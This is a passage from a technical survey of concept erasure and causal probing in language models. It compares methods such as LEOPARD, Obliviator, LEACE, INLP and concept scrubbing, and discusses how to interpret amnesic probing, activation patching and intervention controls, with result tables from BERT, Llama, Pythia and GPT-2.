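The other perfect probe, f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, gives a better result because it is piecewise linear. Where x₁ is greater than |x₂|, f(x) equals 2x₂, so the step sets x₂ to zero. It sends both (1, 0.9) and (1, −0.9) to (1, 0), which removes the class difference between them. Iskander and colleagues used piecewise-linear networks. A step can still fail with these networks if it crosses into a different linear piece.

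On GloVe, their edit reduced the accuracy of a new support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel to 69.9%. The same type of classifier scored 92.5% after RLACE, 94.4% after INLP and 96.2% after kernel erasure. The correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell only slightly, from 0.400 to 0.387. This is a large improvement in protection, but 69.9% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

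### Matching the class distributions

A more direct approach is to train the edit to make the distributions themselves equal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* does this with a method called LEOPARD. It learns an orthogonal projection P with a fixed number of remaining dimensions by minimising the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is the distance between the average feature vectors of the two classes:

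‖E[Φ(PX) | Z = 1] − E[Φ(PX) | Z = 0]‖.

For a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So equal means can guarantee complete erasure if we use such a kernel and apply its feature map after the edit. In practice, training only brings the distance close to zero on a sample. LEOPARD worked better when an orthogonal version of LEACE removed the linear information first.

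The table shows how well nonlinear classifiers predicted gender and profession from BERT's representations of biographies after each edit. FaRM and KRaM are two earlier methods that edit activations with a neural network instead of a projection.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions left | 55.9% | 65.5% |
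| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions left | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Always guessing the most common class | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD brought gender accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of guessing by deleting 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which also reduced profession accuracy by 14.5 points. LEACE has to delete only one dimension to stop linear probes, and a profession classifier retrained afterward is about one point less accurate. Most of LEOPARD's loss in profession accuracy therefore comes from removing the nonlinear information.

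Some of that loss comes from using only projections. In the example with different spreads, no projection short of deleting everything removes the concept, but dividing each vector by its length does. Results on tweets fit this explanation. LEOPARD, which uses a projection, reduced the accuracy of predicting the author's dialect from 88.0% to 57.2%, but sentiment accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM, which are nonlinear, both reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7% and left sentiment accuracy at 73.9%.

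### Obliviator and the cost in usefulness

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, also edits activations nonlinearly. It measures dependence with the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion*. This criterion finds pairs of smooth functions that vary together, one of the edited activation and one of the concept, and sums their squared covariances. With suitable kernel functions, it is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent.

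Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a neural network to reduce the dependence between its output and the concept, while keeping the output dependent on the original activation and, if available, on the labels of the main task.
2. It then finds functions of this output that have zero covariance with the concept but vary strongly with the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

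Obliviator's second step, linear erasure in a feature space, makes the useful information easier for the next network to preserve. Obliviator doesn't rely on this step for protection.

Akbari and colleagues tested the edited activations with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the accuracy of the best one. On biographies and two sets of tweets, Obliviator reduced that accuracy to about chance. The best earlier method left it 12 to 14 percentage points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned for the main task, and 8 to 12 points above when it had not.

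On the tweets, Obliviator reduced task accuracy only a little when it had the task labels, but noticeably more without them. On biographies, the loss was smaller for activations from the newer Llama and DeepSeek models than for those from BERT, and with task labels, DeepSeek's activations lost only a little profession accuracy. Obliviator reduced sentiment accuracy more for the same amount of erasure when the sample was unbalanced, with one dialect making up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

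Akbari and colleagues infer from the DeepSeek result that the loss in task performance reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between the task and the concept. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between models, since their activations come from the same biographies. But if the two are correlated in the data, perfect erasure reduces task performance for any model.

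For example, suppose women and men are equally common, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. After gender is perfectly erased, any classifier must predict "nurse" for the same proportion q of women and men. The classifier is then wrong for at least |0.8 − q| of the women and |0.2 − q| of the men. These add up to at least 0.6, so it is wrong at least 30% of the time overall, even if everyone's profession could be predicted perfectly from the original activations.

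### How much a perfect edit can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information about the original activation X can survive in an edited activation E if E must carry no information about the concept label Z, meaning I(E; Z) = 0. The edit may be random, but it can use only X, not Z. The paper assumes that X takes finitely many values and that each value occurs in only one class, so X determines Z.

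It proves that perfect erasure is possible whenever there are more possible activations than values of the concept. Setting every activation to zero would trivially satisfy I(E; Z) = 0, but an edit can also satisfy it while keeping some information about the activation. Write the probabilities p(x | z) as a matrix with one row for each value of the concept and one column for each activation. Because the matrix has more columns than rows, it has a nonzero vector v in its null space. Now let the edit output 1 with probability ½ + cv(x), for a small nonzero number c, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 is then ½ for every value of the concept, so the output has no information about Z but still has some about X.

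The paper also derives an upper limit on what can survive. Since E depends on Z only through X, the chain rule gives

I(E; X) = I(E; Z) + I(E; X | Z) = I(E; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z).

Because X determines Z, H(X | Z) equals H(X) − H(Z). For two equally common classes, perfect erasure therefore loses at least one bit. The paper constructs an edit that reaches this limit when the classes have the same number of activations with the same list of probabilities. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 in one class, and x₃ and x₄ have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 in the other. Merging x₁ with x₄, and x₂ with x₃, gives both classes the same distribution. The paper hypothesises that this match is necessary to reach the limit. If the probabilities don't match, a random edit can still erase the concept perfectly, but the paper's method then keeps less information.

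One bit is very little compared with the losses in the experiments above, but the number of bits lost doesn't show which information survives. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, for a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse and a male surgeon. We could merge the two nurses into one activation and the two surgeons into another, which removes gender and keeps profession. Or we could merge the female nurse with the male surgeon and the female surgeon with the male nurse. Both edits reach the limit of one bit, but the second leaves no way to predict profession better than by guessing.

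The assumption that activations come from a known, finite set is also strong. It is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary of word vectors, but a language model's activations vary continuously with context. To apply the method to GloVe and to OpenAI's text embeddings, the distributions had to be estimated from samples. The edited embeddings retained less information about gender and religion than those produced by earlier methods and were about as useful, but the guarantee of perfect erasure holds only for the exact distributions.

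### Why a general method may not exist

*LEACE* conjectures that this difficulty is fundamental, and that no efficient method can both preserve other information and stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept unless we know in detail how the data arose. The paper reasons that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no efficient algorithm could decode under standard cryptographic assumptions.

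An encrypted concept would pass every practical test for erasure, even though the activation still contained it. Suppose an activation contains a person's gender, encrypted with a key that is also hidden in the activation. The mutual information between the activation and gender is a full bit, but every classifier anyone could feasibly train would perform at chance, so I_V would be zero for all of them.

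The conjecture concerns the worst case, and there is no evidence that language models encrypt gender. The successes of LEOPARD and Obliviator are compatible with the conjecture, since they show only that the classifiers in those experiments failed to recover the concept. *LEACE* also allows an exception for data generated by a known algorithm, where we may be able to remove the information efficiently by breaking the causal links between the concept and the activation.

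## Whether the model stops using the concept

A probe is separate from the network, while the model's behaviour depends on how its later layers use the activation. Those layers may not use a concept that the probe detects, or may use it in a form that the probe can't detect. To test whether the model stops using the concept, researchers therefore have to run the edited model and observe its output. However, the output can change for reasons other than the loss of the concept, or stay the same because the edit failed.

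### How a deleted concept returns

In a transformer, each layer updates a token's activation in two steps. Attention adds a weighted mixture of vectors computed from other tokens' activations, and then a small nonlinear network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds a vector computed from that token's activation alone. The running total is the *residual stream*. A concept deleted from one token's residual stream at one layer can return by several routes:

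- Attention can copy it from another position. After *The kids in the park*, a model needs to know that the subject is plural. If we delete number from the activation at *park*, the activation at *kids* still has it.
- Later layers can recompute it. An activation with no linearly readable part of speech may still identify the word, and a later layer can work out the part of speech from that. Some components also act as backups, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*: they are normally inactive but start working when an edit disables another component.
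- A nonlinear layer can read what linear probes can't. In the earlier example where the absolute value identifies the class, a layer can compute it by adding the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x).

Jiang's networks give some evidence that nonlinear encodings become linear in this way. At the first layer of a Mamba trained on the bracket task, a probe with a hidden layer was 6 percentage points more accurate than a linear one. One layer later, both probes were more than 99.9% accurate.

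Elazar and colleagues used INLP to delete part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on every later layer to measure how much of it returned. The new probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points lower than probes on the unedited model when the deletion was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points lower when it was in the second half of the network.

The pattern reversed when the researchers hid the word itself from BERT and left only its context. After a deletion at the second layer, probes on later layers scored between 33% and 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. The researchers don't know why the two settings differ. In both, they didn't edit the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, so later layers could still read from those positions.

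### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues call their test *amnesic probing*. It has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to check that the concept is readable.
2. Erase the concept from the activations.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure its accuracy at predicting words.
4. Repeat the run after deleting the same number of random directions instead.
5. Attach the correct labels to the edited activations, retrain the output layer, and check whether accuracy returns.

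If random deletions do as much damage as the erasure, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the concept. If accuracy doesn't return in the last step, the erasure removed something else that the model needed.

The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, where the activations have 768 dimensions. With the words visible in the input, the unedited model predicts about 94% of them correctly.

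| Concept erased | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | After random deletion | After returning the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity tag | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |

The row for the 12 parts of speech is good evidence of reliance, because erasure caused a drop 28 points larger than random deletion did. The row for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because INLP left only 30 dimensions, and a model with 30 random dimensions did almost as badly.

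With the words hidden, erasing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy on determiners such as *the* from 82% to 17%, while random deletion left it at 84%. BERT replaced *and*, *of* and *a* with *rotate*, *say* and *final*. At 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. General damage would also lower accuracy, but we wouldn't expect it to make BERT choose the wrong part of speech so often.

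Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe predicted a concept and how much erasing that concept worsened BERT's performance. They tested only six concepts, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

### Repeating the test with smaller deletions

Much of the uncertainty comes from how many directions INLP deletes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test on three of the concepts with more precise erasers. Each pair of columns below compares an eraser with the same number of random projections.

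| Concept erased | INLP | Random | LEACE | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three concepts, random projections did more damage than INLP, so the test gave no evidence that BERT relies on them. But the comparison was hardly fair. For grammatical relations, INLP made 779 projections. That many random directions span all 768 dimensions and leave nothing of the activation, whereas INLP's directions must have overlapped. A random control of this size can't show whether BERT uses the concept.

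Erasing a concept with LEACE always lowered accuracy more than random deletion did. Returning the labels brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three concepts, compared with 87.1% to 96.6% after INLP. Mean projection gave similar results. But the model's estimated reliance on the concepts was much smaller than with INLP. Erasing the 12 parts of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy by 4 points, compared with 21 for INLP in the same study and 32 in the original study.

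Neither estimate is clean. INLP's includes damage to other information, while LEACE's may miss reliance on information that linear probes can't read.

The choice of eraser can also change which layer seems to matter most. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing at each of BERT's layers separately, with 18 parts of speech. INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions, had its greatest effect at layer 6. LEACE, which deleted 17, had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11.

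Elazar and colleagues had already found the greatest effect at layer 11 with INLP after subtracting the effect of deleting equally many random directions, so INLP didn't necessarily point to the wrong layer. The random control in *LEACE* deleted only 18 dimensions, so it couldn't show how much of INLP's effect at layer 6 came from the number of dimensions it deleted. Elazar and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the words were hidden.

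A peak at layer 11 also doesn't establish that BERT uses part of speech mainly there. An earlier edit leaves more layers that can rebuild the concept, so the effect may be largest at layer 11 partly because too few layers remain to rebuild it.

### Erasing the concept at every layer

*Concept scrubbing*, which *LEACE* introduced, addresses recovery by erasing the concept at every layer in a single run. The edits have to be fitted in sequence, because editing one layer changes the activations at all the later ones:

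1. Fit a LEACE edit to the activations entering the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run that layer on the edited activations.
3. Fit a new edit to the activations entering the next layer, apply it, and continue to the end.

Every token has a part-of-speech label, so the procedure edits every position. This prevents attention from copying the information and later layers from recomputing it, at least for information that a linear readout could use. A nonlinear layer can still use other information before the next edit.

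*LEACE* tested this on two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, with about four million tokens each for fitting and testing. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. *SAL* (spectral attribute removal) is an earlier eraser that deletes the same directions orthogonally, without centring the activations or allowing for correlations between coordinates. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

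| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
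| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information at least doubled the loss in every model, while random deletions of the same rank had almost no effect. *LEACE* presents this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

The size of the increase is harder to interpret. For three of the four Pythia models, LEACE raised the loss above that of the frequency predictor, which uses no context. Losing part-of-speech information can't by itself make a predictor that bad, because the predictor could still use token frequencies. Some of the increase must come from giving frozen layers activations that they weren't trained to process.

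The gap between LEACE and SAL supports this explanation. When both delete the same directions at a layer, a refitted linear probe gets the same information from either set of edited activations, as we saw earlier. Yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. The difference reflects how the later layers respond to where each method moves the activations. *LEACE* concludes that using SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. Using LEACE could also overestimate it, to a lesser degree.

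### Jiang's subspace deletions

Jiang used INLP to compare deleting one direction with deleting a whole subspace. Refitted probes usually recover the concept after one direction is deleted, so deleting one direction doesn't test whether the network needs the concept. On the parity and permutation tasks, it lowered task accuracy by at most 4.9%. An appendix reports larger drops for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the contrast between deleting one direction and deleting a subspace may be less sharp than the main result suggests.

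For the larger deletions, Jiang removed directions until new probes fell to chance or the total reached 100 of the 128 dimensions. The *relative drop* is the fraction of the network's advantage over chance that it loses, so a drop of 1 means that it is guessing. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, the average drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 0.039. Here are six of the ten:

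| Task and network | Directions deleted | Refitted probe | Relative drop | Random subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Permutation, transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Permutation, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% | 0.981 | 0.021 |

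Chance accuracy is 50% for parity and about 17% for permutations. The LSTM lost almost all its accuracy on parity, although a new probe could still predict parity with 86% accuracy. So the network depended on the deleted directions, even though deleting them left information about parity in the activations.

Large drops on these tasks are also less surprising than they might seem. In all the networks except the GRU, Jiang made the deletion after the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output head remain. An output head is normally a linear readout, and Jiang had trained the networks to output exactly what the probes read. An edit that stops linear probes from working there should therefore stop the head from working too. The result shows that deleting one direction is too weak a test, but we learn little from it about how earlier layers compute the answer.

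In one of the four Mamba runs on parity, a new probe scored 51.4% after Jiang deleted 23 directions, but the network still solved the task as accurately as before. This is puzzling because no later layer could have recomputed parity and no other position could have supplied it.

The normalisation step could explain this, because it divides each activation by a measure of its length. Suppose one class is at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the other at (1, 3) and (1, −3), with equal frequency. Both class means are (1, 0). Dividing by length changes the first coordinate to 0.995 for the first class and 0.316 for the second, and a linear head can then separate them. The fitted probe may also have missed a linear readout that the head had learned.

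Jiang fine-tuned the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 768-dimensional activations, and ran INLP with up to 256 deletions. New probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. On parity, the relative drop averaged 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. The drop varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. New probes still scored 53.8% and 63.5%, so Jiang treats these drops as lower bounds on the drop from complete erasure.

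### What a drop in performance can mean

If performance drops after the edit, the model may have relied on the concept, or the edit may have damaged something else. If performance doesn't drop, the model may not need the concept, or the edit may have failed to remove it.

In Jiang's example, a label is stored twice. After we delete the first copy, the model fails if its next layer reads that copy and works normally if the layer reads the second. Neither result shows whether the model can do without the label, because the second copy is still available.

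INLP can also damage information other than the concept. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers could not have learned the concept, but many of them still failed after INLP.

Deleting one direction sometimes has a large and specific effect. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that predicted with 87% accuracy, before the model began its answer, which of two ways it would respond. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the rate of one response from 0% to 86%, and deleting it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length had no effect. This is good evidence that the direction influences the response. But the response didn't disappear, so deleting the direction probably left other information that also leads to it.

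### When the deletion creates the effect

Makelov and colleagues found that an edit can change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They studied *activation patching*, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another input. Patching along a unit vector v replaces only the activation's component in that direction.

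Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃. The coordinate h₁ also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected coordinate with the dormant one. Patching along v from an input x′ changes the activation to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output becomes x′, as it would if v carried the signal.

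Deleting v is just as misleading. The vector v is a perfect linear probe for x, because its score is x/√2. Projecting onto its null space gives (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. The network has lost its function, but h₃ still holds x. The network passed x through h₃, which v doesn't include. The output is zero because the projection gave h₂ a nonzero value, which cancelled the signal from h₃.

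Makelov and colleagues point out that the labels are somewhat arbitrary in such a small network. If we rotate the hidden coordinates, v can take the role of h₃. In a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with *Mary*. Earlier research had found that the model relies partly on a signal for whether the repeated name was the first or second of the pair, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that MLP's activations so that patching along it would act like swapping the order of the two names.

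The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later steps can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that can't affect later steps because it lies in the null space of the MLP's output weights. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, but the part of the direction that later steps can read there is an approximation based on the three attention heads that matter most for this task.

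They therefore recommend intervening on the residual stream, because every update to a token's activation passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces with little mutual information. If two subspaces vary almost independently, changing one is less likely to create a combination that the model never produces.

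### Criteria for a concept's subspace

Deleting exactly the right direction can look like a failure when the concept is correlated with another in the dataset. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model produces *goes* 70% of the time and *walk* 30% of the time, and never *go* or *walks*. Suppose one axis encodes grammatical number (singular or plural) and the other encodes which verb it is. If we delete the number axis, the verb axis still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing that information would require deleting the verb as well.

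Guerner and colleagues avoid this by mixing activations. They split each activation into a part in the concept's subspace and a remainder, then combine the concept part from one context with the remainder from another. This breaks the correlation between the parts. They run the model's output layer on the combinations and measure information with the model's own word probabilities instead of a probe. A good subspace meets four criteria:

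- *erasure*: the remainder gives the model no information about the concept;
- *encapsulation*: the concept part gives it all the information about the concept;
- *containment*: once we know the concept's value, the concept part gives no further information about the next word;
- *stability*: the remainder keeps all the other information about the next word.

They used LEACE to find the subspaces and scored each criterion so that 1 is ideal.

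| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb number, GPT-2 Large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Deleting one direction left other information about the next word almost intact, but the models could still use about a quarter of the number information and over 40% of the gender information. Guerner and colleagues can't tell whether LEACE picked a slightly wrong direction because of correlations in the data, or whether the models encode part of the concept nonlinearly. The mixing also produces activations that may never occur naturally, so the model's response to them may not reflect how it normally works.

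### Separate features for the probe and the output

Palit, Draye and colleagues (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026) found that many of the features that contribute to a probe's score have no effect on the model's next token. They replaced each MLP in Gemma-2-2B with a model that approximates its output as a sum of a few *features*, each a fixed vector with a varying strength. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then removed features that contributed only to the score, only to the next token, or to both.

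| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both lists | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by 60% without changing any tokens, while removing the output-only features changed every token and left the score almost the same. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features for truthfulness changed neither the score nor the token.

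Palit and colleagues conclude that the machinery for representing a concept is separate from the machinery for producing output. This result is partly due to how the features were selected, because the probe-only list excludes every feature that the tracing had linked to the next token. The experiment confirms that the tracing was accurate, which wasn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that the model never uses toxicity. In one of their examples, the model predicts *removed* after a report that quotes a toxic message. That prediction may depend little on the toxicity features, which could still affect a later token or a refusal. The features that appear on both lists also had a large effect on the probe's score, and removing them changed 38% of the tokens.

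### Controls for an intervention test

Several checks make it easier to interpret what happens when researchers delete a concept and run the model:

- Refit probes after the edit, on fresh data. These should include nonlinear probes and cover later layers and other positions, since the concept can return there.
- Match the random control to the edit in variance as well as size. Jiang also deleted random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's, and none of the average relative drops exceeded 0.004.
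- Compare edits at a size where random deletion is harmless. On the bracket task, 100 random directions cost between 0.31 and 0.64 by themselves. With 32 directions, the transformer's drop was 0.83 for the probe's subspace and 0.04 for a random one. The LSTM's drops were 0.57 and 0.28, which is much weaker evidence.
- Read and edit the same vector. A Mamba layer returns its own output separately from the running total. A researcher who stores only the running total is one layer behind, and Jiang found that this changes the vector by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at the ends.
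- Fix the rule for choosing a layer in advance. On the bracket task, probes were perfect at several layers in a row. Choosing the "best" one gave layer 2 in some Mamba runs, where deleting a direction cost 0.12 to 0.14, and layer 3 in others, where it cost nothing.
- Return the correct labels, as in amnesic probing, to see whether the missing concept accounts for the damage.
- Change the concept's value as well as deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) takes this approach. If the model relies on the concept, its output should change in the way that the new value predicts, which general damage is unlikely to imitate.
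- Run the same test on a model that is known to ignore the concept, as Kumar and colleagues did. Any drop in that model's performance is a false alarm, and its size indicates how large a drop has to be in the model under study before it counts as evidence.
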